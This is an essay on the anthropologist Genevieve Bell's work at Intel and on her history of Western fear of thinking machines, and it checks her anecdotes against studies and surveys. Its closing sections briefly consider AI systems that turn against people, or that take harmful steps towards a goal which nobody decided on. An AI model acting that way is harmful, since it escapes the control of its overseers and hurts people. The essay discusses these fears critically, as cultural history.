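# Genevieve Bell at Intel: public talks and interviews on robots, big data and human-centred technology, 2005–2017

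## Bell's work at Intel and what she said people want from technology

Genevieve Bell is an Australian anthropologist who joined the American chipmaker Intel in 1998 and spent most of the next two decades studying how people live with technology. She also became one of the company's best-known public speakers. In talks and interviews she argued that Western fear of intelligent machines is much older than the machines, and that social scientists should help decide what gets built. She also argued that "big data", the 2010s name for very large collections of digital records and the methods for finding patterns in them, has a long history. These arguments rest on her view that people's wants change far more slowly than their devices do.

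Bell, an anthropologist like her mother, spent much of her childhood in the 1970s and 1980s at her mother's field sites in Aboriginal communities in central and northern Australia. She earned a doctorate at Stanford in 1998 with a thesis on the history of the Carlisle Indian Industrial School, a US government school for Native American children. Intel made her an Intel Fellow, a senior technical rank, in November 2008. Intel (2010) announced that she would lead a new laboratory for "Interaction and Experience Research". According to Webstock's *Genevieve Bell*, she moved to the Australian National University in February 2017 as a professor in its College of Engineering and Computer Science. She was the university's vice-chancellor from January 2024 to September 2025.

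### Why a chipmaker paid for ethnography

Ethnographers study people by spending time with them where they live and work, observing and interviewing them. Bell jokingly called this "deep hanging out", according to Silicon Republic's *The Friday Interview*. One of her projects covered 100 families in seven countries over three years, to see how local habits in Asia shaped the way people used technology. The usual argument for ethnography is that surveys and focus groups can only collect answers to questions somebody thought to ask. Allen Batteau, an anthropologist at Wayne State University, made roughly this argument to Phillips (2006), in *They're watching you*.

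In the 1990s personal computers were moving from offices into homes, and Intel did not know what people would do with them there. In *Being Human in a Digital World*, a keynote at the 2014 Web Directions conference in Sydney, Bell described her first day at the company. Her boss wanted help with women, and when Bell asked which women, the boss said all of them. The boss also wanted help with "ROW", short for "rest of world", which meant everywhere outside America. Bell understood her job was to "explain everyone who wasn't in the building to everyone who was".

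Bell's group had to translate what it learned about people into terms engineers could use. She told Scientific American, in *Intel Sees a Future Where We Will Form "Relationships" with Our Gadgets*, that the group turned what it saw in the field into prototypes so that engineers could ask what it would take to manufacture them. Some were sketches or "smoke and mirrors", and others fully worked. She gave Webb (2011), in *Intel anthropologist*, the example of the fan that cools a processor. Her team had found that people love television because one button gets them a story, but engineers didn't see how this affected their work. Bell replied that a fan starting up mid-story would ruin it, so a chip for the living room had to run cool enough not to need one.

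Kenyon (2006), in *The Rise of Ethnography at Intel*, counted about two dozen ethnographers at the company, with eight more positions vacant. By 2014 Bell ran a team of about 100 researchers, not all of them anthropologists.

### Reading the talks as evidence

Most of what the public knows of this research comes from Bell's own talks and interviews, in which she repeats stories and the details change. The assignment to explain women and the rest of the world appears in a 2011 profile by Pocket-lint, and the half about women appears again in an interview with the journalist Alexis Madrigal that Little Green Footballs excerpted. In 2014 Bell said that she gave up a tenure-track post at Stanford for Intel. Stanford University's *Genevieve Bell* (2009) lists her as a former lecturer, and in Phillips's account she was still looking for a faculty position when a stranger in a bar put her in touch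 with the company. Bell also said in 2014 that, before she took the job, she warned Intel she was a radical feminist with Marxist tendencies, but she told Phelan (2013), in *Technology's foremost fortune teller*, that she gave the warning on her first day.

This is a reason to check any number or date from a talk before relying on it, but none of it is sinister or affects her arguments.

In September 2013 Bell told software developers at an Intel conference that people want mobile technology to be truly personal, unburden them, keep them in the moment and help them become their better selves. Intel's press release presented these four wants alongside demonstrations of low-power chips and an invitation to developers to work with the company. IT-Online reported that the findings were based on over 250,000 interviews in 45 countries. For a team of 100, that is over 2,500 interviews each, so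 few can have been long visits to people's homes, and presumably most were ordinary market research.

### "Yesterday's Tomorrows"

Bell set out her thinking more carefully in "Yesterday's Tomorrows", an academic paper she published with the computer scientist Paul Dourish in 2007, with some grant money from Intel. It concerns ubiquitous computing, a research field that grew out of Mark Weiser's work at Xerox PARC in the late 1980s. Weiser imagined computers spreading into everyday surroundings until people hardly noticed them. Bell and Dourish reviewed the 108 papers in the field's main conference proceedings from 2001 to 2004 and found that 47% still described that world as one that would soon arrive.

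They called this habit the "proximate future" and thought it did harm in two ways. Researchers who always look at what comes next can treat what people do with computers today as out of date. They can also leave awkward problems to whoever puts the technology into use, assuming those problems will have gone away by then.

Bell and Dourish thought the future had partly arrived, in places where American researchers were not looking. In Singapore, 92% of people had a mobile phone by the end of 2004. People texted a location code to summon a taxi, and since 1998 an electronic system had charged drivers a varying toll to enter the business district. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the government helped set up online shrines so families could honour their ancestors without crowding into cemeteries. In South Korea, 77% of households had a computer, yet gaming parlours flourished because Koreans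 kept their homes private and preferred to socialise elsewhere. Of the Koreans who used the internet on a phone, 40% reported doing so at home and only 30% on the move. Neither country looked much like Weiser's vision, which was set in offices and concerned with getting work done. Governments had planned much of the infrastructure and described it as benefiting society, not just individual users.

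Bell and Dourish argued that no infrastructure is ever seamless, in reply to the objection that patchy phone coverage and incompatible standards are not what Weiser meant. Their examples include second-hand European cars in Ghana, which a local trade in improvised repair keeps on the road.

That seems right about infrastructure, but if any untidy mixture of phones, cameras and toll gates counts as ubiquitous computing, Weiser's prediction was bound to come true somewhere. Their evidence also relies on official statistics, which are better at showing how many people own a phone than what it is like to live with one. Dourish and Bell expanded the argument into a book, *Divining a Digital Future* (2011).

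### Five things that stay and five that move

By 2014 Bell had broadened this suspicion of novelty into a general claim that people notice what changes and forget what stays the same. She gave the Sydney audience the example of cricket. The rules, pay, training and broadcasting had all changed since the early 1980s, but Australians still wanted to beat the English. She then offered two lists.

Bell's list of what stays constant in people starts with their need for friends and family. Much early telephone traffic was gossip about children and clothes, and in central Australia during Bell's childhood, the radio-telephone network opened to everyone for three hours in the afternoon so that people could shout to each other across thousands of kilometres. People also want a community that shares their interests or values, which might once have meant a guild or a union and now might mean Pinterest.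 They want to belong to something larger than their own lives, such as a nation, a church or a cause. Bell found technology's part in this harder to identify, but pointed to political movements on Twitter, from the Arab Spring to Hong Kong's umbrella protests and, with some hesitation, Gamergate. People use objects such as clothes, cars and phones to show others and themselves who they are. They also keep secrets and tell lies, mostly small ones that spare feelings.

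Bell's other list is of things she said had been changing for at least 250 years, though people now tend to blame the internet for all of them.

Reputation came first on Bell's list, and she illustrated it with a study from her own laboratory. Her team was working on smart set-top boxes for televisions. People had complained about the effort of updating their social media profiles with what they were watching, so the researchers offered to have the box post it automatically. People in several countries flatly refused, because they had been lying about what they watched. Other people in her research were asked to imagine a home where the fridge, the bathroom scales and the washing machine exchange data. They assumed the appliances would gossip about them, and they were sure that a fridge had an opinion of its owner even when told it did not.

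The next theme is boredom and surprise. People like the familiar until they suddenly tire of it, and recommendation software based on past choices is bad at detecting that change. Bell wanted a phone that, when its owner was likely to want coffee, would occasionally give directions to a work of art first. She also described a tension between being like other people and being different from them, a worry she traced back to regular shipping between Europe and the United States. Another theme is time. Clocks fixed the hours, electric light made the night usable, and mobile devices now work best when permanently connected, although their owners do better with regular breaks. The last theme is being forgotten. Bell thought a perfect record of everything a person has said and done would take away the chance to be forgiven and start again.

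Bell told designers that a product that serves one of the stable needs is "always a winner". She said the things in flux are harder to work on but leave more room for brilliance, and her one request was that somebody in the audience work on them. She also advised designers to look critically at their own work, because people build their biases and blind spots into what they make.

### How the claims hold up

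The least reliable passage in the talk is about lying. Bell said that a colleague at Cornell had surveyed Americans on dating sites and that 100% of them admitted to lying in their profiles. Men added about three inches to their height, she said, and women took off five pounds. She did not name the colleague, but Jeffrey Hancock, then at Cornell, fits the description. For *The Truth about Lying in Online Dating Profiles* (2007), Hancock, Toma and Ellison used a better method than a survey. They brought 80 online daters in New York into a laboratory, measured their height and weight, took their age from their driving licences and compared the results with their profiles.

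| | Bell's version, 2014 | The measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Who lied | 100% admitted it | 81% were inaccurate on height, weight or age |
| Men's height | about 3 inches added | 0.57 inches added on average |
| Women's weight | 5 pounds taken off | 8.5 pounds taken off on average |
| Men against women | men lie more often | no reliable difference in frequency |

*Separating Fact From Fiction*, a fuller report by Toma and colleagues on the same 80 daters, found that they rated their own profiles as highly accurate, at 4.65 out of 5 on average. The largest lie about height in the sample was three inches. Hancock and colleagues suggested that extreme lies of this kind are memorable and get passed around, which may be why people think online dating is worse than it is. Bell's anecdote looks like an example of this. Her underlying point still holds in a weaker form. Most of the daters shaded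 the truth, in a way Hancock and colleagues called "frequent but slight", and those with bigger inaccuracies tended to rate their own accuracy lower.

A bigger problem is that the stable needs are very broad. Almost every successful product involves friends, community, purpose, self-expression or secrecy, so the list can be used to explain almost any success after the fact. Bell drew her examples almost entirely from products that were doing well at the time. Two of them, the video service Vine and the anonymous messaging app Secret, closed within a few years, although people needed friends and secrets as much as ever. Serving a lasting need may well be necessary for a lasting product, but it is clearly not enough, so the claim that it is "always a winner" is wrong.

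The lists are also hard to separate. Bell said that people have worried about their reputation for as long as they have lived together, so this concern seems as stable as anything on the stable list. The viewers who refused automatic posting could equally illustrate the need to keep secrets, or the way people use their tastes to show who they are.

The set-top box study is much better evidence because it tested the researchers' assumption and showed it was wrong. They took a complaint at face value, offered the obvious fix and learned that the chore was useful to people. A questionnaire about annoyances would not have shown this. The result also counts against the first of Bell's four wants from 2013, which she explained to Phelan as wanting devices "to know us" and to act on our behalf. People did not want this when the device might reveal information about them to others.

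Bell did not tell the Sydney audience how many people took part in the study or name the countries. Three years earlier, describing what seems to be the same research to Webb, she spoke of testing people with "future scenarios" and did not mention a box. What people say about an imagined television is weaker evidence than what they do with a real one. The reasons they gave are at least consistent. One person told the researchers that a girlfriend had put the show on and left the room, and Bell told Pocket-lint that people claimed to watch only "ironically".

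### Whether the research changed anything at Intel

The clearest product example is Intel's China Home Learning PC. The company's anthropologists found that parents in China saw a home computer as a threat to schoolwork because the web was one click away, and the PC came with a physical lock and key that shut the web off. Bell told Phillips that it was "what people wanted", but her remark does not show how many people bought one.

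Television is the better-documented case and a less happy one. Bell had already criticised Viiv, an earlier Intel scheme to bring the PC to the television, arguing that nobody wants a TV that behaves like a PC. In a TechRadar article quoted in Experientia's *Intel: it's all about the experience*, she joked that this was how she got her job in the company's Digital Home team. From 2005 her group observed people watching television in India, Japan, Britain and the United States. Bell and her colleague Brian David Johnson wrote in MIT Technology Review's *Watching Viewers* that the results "directly informed" the design of the processors inside the new Google TV devices and the Boxee Box, but they did not say which findings led to which chip features.

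Bell had told HEXUS that viewers would not be happy to swap the remote control for a keyboard (*Intel's anthropologist talks TV tech*). Yet the first Google TV box, which Logitech built around an Intel chip and sold for $299, came with a keyboard (Fortune, *A mouse maker roars with Google TV*, 2010). A year later Logitech's chief executive called the venture a "big mistake". Together with operational errors abroad, it had cost the company more than $100 million in operating profit (Los Angeles Times, *Logitech says Google TV was a ‘big mistake’*, 2011). Intel had less than 2% of the market for television chips in the first half of 2011 (Tom's Hardware, *Intel Ditching Smart TV Business*), and in October it wound down the group responsible for them (Shimpi, *Intel Focuses on Tablets, Winds Down Digital Home Group*, 2011).

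The keyboard, if anything, suggests that the fieldwork was right and that a chip supplier's anthropologists had little say over the finished product. Diane Bryant, who ran Intel's data centre business, may have made a fairer claim for Bell's influence when she told the New York Times that Bell's organisation had managed to "shift our mind-set" (quoted in Marshall University, 2014). Her claim is plausible, but such a shift is very hard to measure.

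Other anthropologists had doubts about corporate anthropology. Suchman (2007), in *Anthropology as 'Brand'*, examined how companies consume anthropology in marketing and public relations as well as in research. A company benefits from being seen to employ an anthropologist, whatever the anthropologist finds, which is an awkward point for Bell given her fame as a speaker. Some of the sharpest criticism came from Intel's own researchers. Nafus and Anderson (2006) wrote that corporate ethnographers justify themselves by claiming special access to "real people", as though insights could be collected without interpretation. They admitted to talking this way themselves. They published this at a conference that Intel sponsored and that one of them had helped to organise. In *Skillful Strategy, Artful Navigation & Necessary Wrangling*, Intel ethnographers wrote that an academic can stop at theory,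 whereas they had to produce things that would run on Intel processors "with high profit margins and in high volume".

Bell answered the charge of selling out by saying that her old department chair, who was horrified by her move to Intel, suffered from "a failure of imagination", and that universities also take money from complicated sources. This answers people who think industry work cannot be real anthropology, but not those who worry about what gets left out when findings have to help sell chips. Her 2014 talk offers evidence on both sides of that worry. Bell told her audience that people need to be disconnected, bored and forgotten, which runs against a chipmaker's commercial interests, but she then recommended all three as openings for new technology.

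## Where Bell said the fear of intelligent machines comes from

In 2011, soon after Apple launched its voice assistant Siri, someone posted a YouTube video of Siri talking to a Furby, a furry toy that babbles. Siri mistook the babble for requests and once offered to look for businesses called "Kill Her". Bell watched the clip repeatedly before she worked out that she liked it because it looked to her like a kinship diagram, with the Furby as a grandparent that could only talk and Siri as a grandchild that could also listen. She told Scientific American that people were moving from human-computer interactions, in which they tell a device what to do, to "human-computer relationships".

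Bell told the engineers she worked with at Intel that listening devices might offer people care, attention and reciprocity. The engineers all disagreed, saying that if a machine could have a relationship with people, it would kill them next.

Bell wanted to know how sensible engineers had got from a Furby to the Terminator so quickly. Her fullest answer is in *Magic Thinking* (2013), the text of her London keynote to the Ethnographic Praxis in Industry Conference (EPIC). The talk was about the "sociotechnical imagination", her term for the shared stories through which people picture what technology is and will do.

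Bell's hopeful view of Siri is also open to question. Brooke Gladstone, who interviewed her for WNYC Studios, asked whether the relationship was real or only felt that way, and remarked that her own glasses didn't miss her when she was away. Bell replied that people have always had relationships with objects such as cars, but agreed that reciprocity was the important word. Neither cars nor the Siri of 2013 reciprocated, so Bell had found at most the promise of a relationship.

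Her explanation of the engineers' fear has four premises, though she did not number them:

1. Clocks, the telescope, the microscope and the philosophy of René Descartes ended magic in the West, and fear moved from magic to technology.
2. Descartes made thinking the mark of the human, so a thinking machine is a threat.
3. Later events and stories, from a clockwork duck to *Blade Runner*, carried the fear forward.
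4. People who do not define humanity by thinking do not have the fear.

### From magic to machinery

Bell used "magic" as anthropologists do, to mean things that people can neither see nor explain, and that they find both wonderful and terrifying. She told the EPIC audience that magic died in Europe between the early 1500s and 1637. Public clocks had already divided up the day, and from the mid-1500s people who could afford a watch could carry the time with them. After the telescope appeared in about 1608, people stopped seeing the earth as the centre of the universe. In the 1620s and 1630s, the microscope let them see that an insect had parts they could study. Then Descartes published "I think, therefore I am", and in Bell's account Europeans from then on expected to be able to inspect and explain everything.

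In the keynote, Bell said little about why losing magic should frighten anyone, but she explained it in an interview for Splinter's *Why we fear technology*. She said people had once blamed misfortune on the devil and managed their fear with gods and sprites. Science made the world knowable but no less frightening, so "the fear attaches itself to the technology". Her examples were trains, electricity, radio, television and the internet.

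The dates do not fit very well. Europe's witch trials peaked between about 1560 and 1650, when rich people already owned watches, and Descartes argued in the same 1637 book that God exists. Machines and magic also coexisted for a long time. Europeans were building machines to inspire awe and terror well before the scientific revolution. In *Frolicsome Engines*, Riskin (2016) described medieval and Renaissance churches with mechanical Christs that blinked and grimaced on the cross and mechanical devils that howled and stuck out their tongues.

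A bigger difficulty is that the theory can explain any fear if fear never goes away and only changes its object. Bell told Splinter that people first saw cars as "rapacious monsters designed to kill children". Cars did kill children, which explains why parents worried without any theory about the devil. To show that fear had moved, Bell would have needed evidence that people grew more afraid of technology as they grew less afraid of magic, and she offered none. The theory also applies as much to a steam engine as to Siri, but the engineers were afraid of something that could hold a conversation.

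### Thinking as the mark of the human

Bell used Descartes to explain that narrower fear. If thinking is what makes people special, anything else that thinks is a rival, and she said the anxiety "ratchets up" as machines get closer to thinking.

Descartes did not expect machines to rival people. He believed that living bodies were machinery, and Riskin thinks he almost certainly visited the water-powered figures in the royal gardens at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, where he lived for a time. Lifelike machines helped to inspire his philosophy, which reverses Bell's order of events. But in his 1637 book he argued that no machine could arrange words to answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it. A machine is a rival only to someone who accepts Descartes's view of people but thinks he was wrong about machines. Many engineers do, so the premise is still plausible, but it would mean the fear began when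 thinking machines started to look possible, much later than 1637.

Bell's stronger claim, that the death of magic was also "the birth of fear", is wrong. Nextgov's *What Exactly is a Robot?* (2016) traces distrust of machines that come to life at least as far back as tales of the golem, a clay figure brought to life by a rabbi in Jewish legend. The Talmud, more than a thousand years older than Descartes's book, has a story about a rabbi who made a man and sent him to a colleague. The colleague spoke to the man, got no answer and told him to return to his dust. People were already telling stories in which conversation distinguishes a real human from a made one.

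Bell knew this tradition. She mentioned the golem to Splinter as an example of fear about "who gets to make life", and called making life the business of gods. This religious fear of trespassing doesn't depend on Descartes or the end of magic, so she can claim at most that Descartes changed an old fear.

If thinking makes people special, a thinking machine might make them feel ordinary or irrelevant, but it does not follow that the machine would kill them. Bell relied on stories to explain the fear of being killed.

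### Ducks, looms and Frankenstein

Bell thought the fear of intelligent machines began with automata, clockwork machines made to seem alive. In her account, European watchmakers built them from leftover parts after selling a watch to everyone who could afford one. Her favourite was the duck that Jacques de Vaucanson built in the 1730s. It waddled, clattered its bill, swallowed pellets, gurgled and excreted, although Vaucanson had loaded the droppings beforehand.

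Bell said the gut of Vaucanson's duck was the first commercial use of vulcanised rubber. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanisation in 1839, a century after Vaucanson built the duck, though according to *Jacques Vaucanson's Automata* Vaucanson may have invented the first flexible rubber tube for it. The error is minor. More importantly, nobody in the story is afraid. Bell said the duck delighted European royalty, and by then Europeans had been enjoying such machines for centuries. Riskin describes mechanical monkeys at a French chateau in the late 1200s, where later owners added figures that drenched visitors. By 1580 the essayist Montaigne had seen so many water-powered automata that he was bored with them.

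Bell turned next to looms, as Vaucanson had. The American Physical Society recounts that protests in France made the king back down, and that Joseph-Marie Jacquard succeeded with an automated loom fifty years after Vaucanson had failed. Bell's main example was the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. They invented a leader, Ned Ludd, so that no real person would be in danger, and spread instructions for breaking looms through songs in pubs. She misdated Lord Byron's speech defending them in Parliament to 1813, which does not affect her argument. Byron gave it in February 1812, against a bill to make frame-breaking punishable by death. The Luddites are good evidence that people resist machines that threaten their livelihoods, but a loom neither thinks nor looks alive, so their example is poor evidence of a fear of machine intelligence.

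*Frankenstein* is the most important of Bell's stories. Mary Shelley heard about the Luddites at her father's table and saw experiments with electricity in London. She started the novel in Switzerland in 1816, after Byron, who was bored, told his guests to write stories. Bell said that the same evening produced the first vampire story, by Byron's doctor, and the first zombie story, by Shelley's half-sister. The doctor, John Polidori, later published *The Vampyre*. Bell's argument about machines does not depend on the zombie story, which appears to be a mistake. Claire Clairmont was Shelley's stepsister, and no zombie story by her is known. Shelley listed four writers in her own account of the contest, and Clairmont was not among them.

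Bell's reading of *Frankenstein* is a more serious problem. She said the novel gave birth to the notion that something people make will try to kill them once it "gets intelligent enough". But Shelley's creature is still gentle after it learns to speak and read. It becomes a murderer after its maker abandons it and everyone it approaches drives it away, and Bell's own summary includes the words "we reject it". Intelligence makes the creature more dangerous, but it turns against people because they reject it, which is not what the engineers had in mind.

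Bell turned next to Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, and Byron's daughter Ada Lovelace, whom she called the first programmer. Bell dated this to 1856, but Babbage was working on his engines by the 1830s, and Lovelace published her notes on them in 1843 and died in 1852. Riskin supports the line of descent from automata to automatic looms to Babbage, but warns that none of these people thought in terms of programming or information, which are twentieth-century ideas. Lovelace also expressed a view close to the opposite of fear. She wrote that Babbage's machine could not originate anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do.

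Bell's account of Alan Turing contains the most mistakes. She said he was born in Orissa, India, and that after the war the British government punished him for being gay by taking away his security clearance and exiling him to Manchester. There, she said, he turned to theory and wrote his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. In fact Turing was born in London, had been a theorist since the 1930s, and took a post at Manchester in 1948. The police arrested him in 1952, two years after the paper appeared. The mistake about his birthplace is trivial, but the order of events matters a little more, because Bell's version makes the paper look like the work of a man in disgrace. Still, her argument depends only on what the paper proposed.

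Turing proposed that a questioner exchange written messages with a person and a machine, and that the machine pass if the questioner cannot tell which is which. Bell took this as a sign that the West was still measuring humanity by its thinking. She also told the EPIC audience that no machine had passed the test, a claim that is now out of date. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test in 2025 with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. People judged models given the right prompts to be human as often as they did actual humans, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

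Bell ended with *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, the Philip K. Dick novel that *Blade Runner* was based on. She pointed out that Dick assumed machines would think and was more interested in whether they would feel. His bounty hunters identify androids by testing their empathy. This is awkward for her, because a story that defines humanity by feeling is at least as unsettling as one that defines it by reason, so the fear can't depend very heavily on Descartes.

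### What the word "robot" adds

In the keynote, Bell left out the play that probably did most to spread the idea of murderous machines. She discussed the history of robots in a lecture at the Rochester Institute of Technology in September 2014, published in 2018 as "Making life: a brief history of human–robot interaction". Her clearest account of the word "robot" is in *Seeing Eternity in a Daffodil* (2015), her summary of a related talk. She argued that the word caught on at once around the world in the 1920s because it joined two things people had already done: building mechanical people and imagining making life.

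The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, who took it from "robota", meaning drudgery or servitude. As Riskin notes, Čapek's robots are closer to clones than to machines, because their makers grow them in vats. They replace human workers and then rise up and kill nearly everyone.

This is much closer to what the engineers told Bell than *Frankenstein* is. It also combines the Luddites' worry about work with the older worry about making life, which she had treated as separate episodes. But the play also spread beyond the West. A Tokyo theatre staged it in 1924, so Japanese audiences had a killer-robot story almost as early as anyone.

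### Japan and the robot zone

Bell looked to the medieval Islamic world and Japan for people who did not have this fear. Three Persian brothers, the Banu Musa, wrote a book of ingenious devices in about 850, and the engineer al-Jazari produced another in 1206. Their machines included birds that poured water for washing before prayer. In Japan, craftsmen took apart imported European clocks and learned to build automata called karakuri, including a small one that carries a cup of tea across a table and returns when the guest has put the cup back. Bell said these devices were about grace and ritual, and nobody meant them to replace anyone.

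That is not quite right. Riskin describes an al-Jazari fountain in which small figures offer soap powder and then a towel to the person washing. This is a servant's job, as is the Japanese tea carrier's, and the tea carrier's makers dressed it as a person. People evidently enjoyed these machines, but the French enjoyed theirs too.

Bell also said that English machinery reached Japan by the 1820s and that nobody smashed it. But Japan was closed to almost all Western trade until the 1850s, and its first cotton mill with English spinning machines opened in 1867, so there was no such machinery to smash in the 1820s. This is the most serious historical mistake in the keynote, because Bell used the absence of Japanese Luddites as evidence.

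Her best-known example dates from about 2012, when she saw a road sign on a drive outside Tokyo and got out of the moving car to photograph it. Her companions explained that it marked a zone for autonomous robots, which kept within two metres of the kerb. She asked whether this worried them. They said Americans would worry because they think technology will kill them, but in Japan "the robots are our friends". They talked about the friendly robots in the comics they had grown up with.

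The story records the opinions of only one carload of people, and somebody had thought the robots needed a warning sign. Unease about robots exists in Japan too. Masahiro Mori, the Japanese roboticist who described the "uncanny valley" in 1970, was trying to explain why people so often find almost-human machines repulsive.

Surveys are a better test, and some were available when Bell spoke. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands. The Japanese were significantly more concerned about what robots might do to society. A larger study, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007), gave 467 people from seven countries a 14-item questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots, scored from 1 to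 5.

The Japanese were slightly more negative than Americans about interacting with robots (1.75 against 1.49), robots' influence on society (2.63 against 2.32) and robots with emotions (2.84 against 2.77), but none of these differences was statistically significant. Compared with Germans, the Japanese were less negative about interaction and social influence and more negative about emotions. The sample was far from typical, since about half of it came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and only 59 people were American. Even so, the results don't support the idea that Americans fear robots and the Japanese do not.

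Later polling on AI fits Bell's account better. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on Pew Research Center surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 5,023 in the United States. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
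|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |

The gap between the United States and Japan is large, comes from nationally representative samples, and is in the direction Bell would have predicted. But Germans gave almost the same answers as the Japanese, and the French were closer to Japan than to the United States, even though Descartes was French. The Japanese mostly chose the middle answer and were not especially excited. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so many of the people who said they were concerned may have been thinking about jobs or misinformation rather than machines that kill.

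Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as countries that are more nervous and less excited about AI than others. Bell's main characters after the duck, from Ned Ludd to Turing, are nearly all English, so if people pick up the fear from stories in their own language, we would expect English-speaking countries to share it, and Descartes would explain little of it. But Pew found Italians, Brazilians and Greeks about as concerned as Americans, and stories in English don't explain that.

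## What the history of fear says about whether AI is dangerous

Even a correct account of where a fear came from does not show whether the fear is justified. Bell mostly studied the history, but interviewers kept asking her about the danger. In Engadget's *The next wave of AI is rooted in human culture and history* (2016), she said she had wanted to know why talk about AI always came with talk of machines replacing or killing people. She attributed this to old stories about creating life, such as the golem and *Frankenstein*.

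Bell thought this unease, which might be called the Frankenstein anxiety, was largely about being human. She suggested to Engadget that when people recoil from a technology, "it's not because they're afraid of the science, they're afraid of themselves". She pointed out that people have never agreed on who counts as fully human. Two hundred years ago the West did not include Aboriginal Australians, and zoologists have since found logic, toolmaking and language in animals. Thinking machines add to this disagreement.

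### Being killed and being left behind

The Frankenstein anxiety covers two fears that have little in common. In *The Terminator*, machines try to exterminate people. In *Her* (2013), one of the films that National Geographic says shape how people think about AI, a man and his AI assistant fall in love. The assistant never threatens him, but it outgrows him and leaves.

Bell told Splinter that fear of technology is often about "rendering humans irrelevant". She connected this fear with losing the skills people have in their hands and bodies, and with nostalgia for a past that never existed. Splinter cited the revival of vinyl records and home crafts as an example of the same feeling.

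A later survey of stories about AI supports the distinction. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) examined 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and grouped the hopes and fears they found into four matching pairs.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Having one's desires fulfilled | People becoming redundant to each other |
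| Power over others | AI turning against people |

The engineers who told Bell that a listening machine would kill them feared the last of these. Her fear of irrelevance covers being redundant both at work and in love. Cave and Dihal thought that control connects each hope with its fear, which makes sense, since a machine that does all the work helps the people who control it and threatens everyone else. They also argued that such stories can influence how people develop and regulate AI even when they have little to do with the real technology, which is a good reason to study them.

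Both fears date back at least to the 1940s, when the first electronic computers appeared. Oxford University Press (2018) quotes newspapers from that decade warning that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products". The newspapers also predicted that thinking machines would make essential workers redundant and leave people pushing buttons for an "aristocracy of super-minds".

The fear of irrelevance is now partly a question about jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reported on a study that found the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The study attributed the gap to people never being hired and named AI as a possible cause. The shortfall alone cannot show what caused it, but hiring records could help establish the cause in a way that the history of *Frankenstein* cannot.

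### Mori's answer and Bell's

When discussing killer robots, Bell liked to quote Mori, the roboticist who proposed the uncanny valley. She told the EPIC audience that Mori expected robots to reach buddhahood before people do, because robots are capable of infinite patience. His book *The Buddha in the Robot* makes the milder claim that robots have the potential for buddhahood.

Bell described Mori's view of the fear of robots in a 2020 podcast interview, Seriously Social's *Artificial Intelligence*. According to Mori, people who are anxious about robots, including whether they will kill us, are really anxious about what humans can do to each other. Humans, not robots, bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

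This is right about bombs, because a bomb does nothing until somebody decides to drop it, so it makes sense to worry about the people who decide. The comparison works less well for software that chooses its own steps towards a goal, which could take a harmful step that nobody decided on. The people who built it would still be responsible, but we can't work out from that how likely the harm is.

Bell called Mori's view "one way of looking at it". Another, she said, was that computer systems can become so complex that people struggle to see what the systems are doing or explain it. She told Seriously Social that fears of AI are "not irrational", given what people did with technology in the twentieth century, and that people should be cautious with these systems because they are powerful and can spread quickly. These concerns are much closer to those of AI safety researchers than anything in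 her history of automata.

Four years earlier, in a 2016 interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, Bell had made the fear sound more like a phase. She described a "wow-ahh-hmm curve", loosely modelled on the consultancy Gartner's chart of how excitement about a new technology rises, collapses and levels off. People are amazed at first, then ask whether the technology will kill them, and finally ask whether that is all it does. Bell thought AI was somewhere in the middle of this curve.

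The curve describes fairly well how people react to many gadgets, but it doesn't show which gadgets are safe. People can be amazed, then alarmed, then bored by a gadget whether or not it later hurts them.

Bell also told O'Reilly that the "traditional fears" about AI were different from the "reasonable questions" about how people were building it. The traditional fears included whether AI will be safe and what it means to have machines that act autonomously. Those seem like reasonable questions too, and calling them traditional fears makes them easier to dismiss.

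### Wonder, radium and the uncanny valley

At the end of "Magic Thinking", Bell asked the designers and researchers in the room to counter the fear by making technology that produces wonder, so that people would have something else to build their stories on. Her model was early electric light, which people travelled to New York just to see. She described a power plant owner in Niagara who wanted to sell his surplus electricity. He held a party where young women known as "electric fairies" skated around a metal track in the floor with glowing light bulbs in their hands.

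The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke said that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Bell reversed this, saying that technology people cannot tell from magic is the advanced kind and the kind worth designing.

Part of her advice concerned Mori's uncanny valley, a dip in the graph of how much people like robots against how human the robots look. In Mori's account, liking rises with likeness, drops suddenly when the likeness is almost complete, and would return if the likeness became perfect. Many roboticists want to cross the valley as fast as possible, but Bell suggested that designers "set up camp there instead".

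She seems to have meant that machines should openly be something between plain tools and imitation people. The idea is appealing, but the uncanny valley is the wrong place for it, because that is by definition where people feel most uneasy. In 1970 Mori advised designers to stop before the valley and make robots that are likeable without looking very human. The little Japanese tea carrier that Bell admired fits his advice better than hers.

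Another of Bell's own examples raises a more serious problem. After Marie Curie discovered radium in 1898, companies sold it as "eternal sunshine" in drinks, lipstick, nail polish and suppositories. A 1904 Broadway musical had a Radium Dance. Young women in watch factories painted luminous numbers on dials and shaped their brushes with their lips, swallowing a little radium each time. Many of these "radium girls" fell ill and died.

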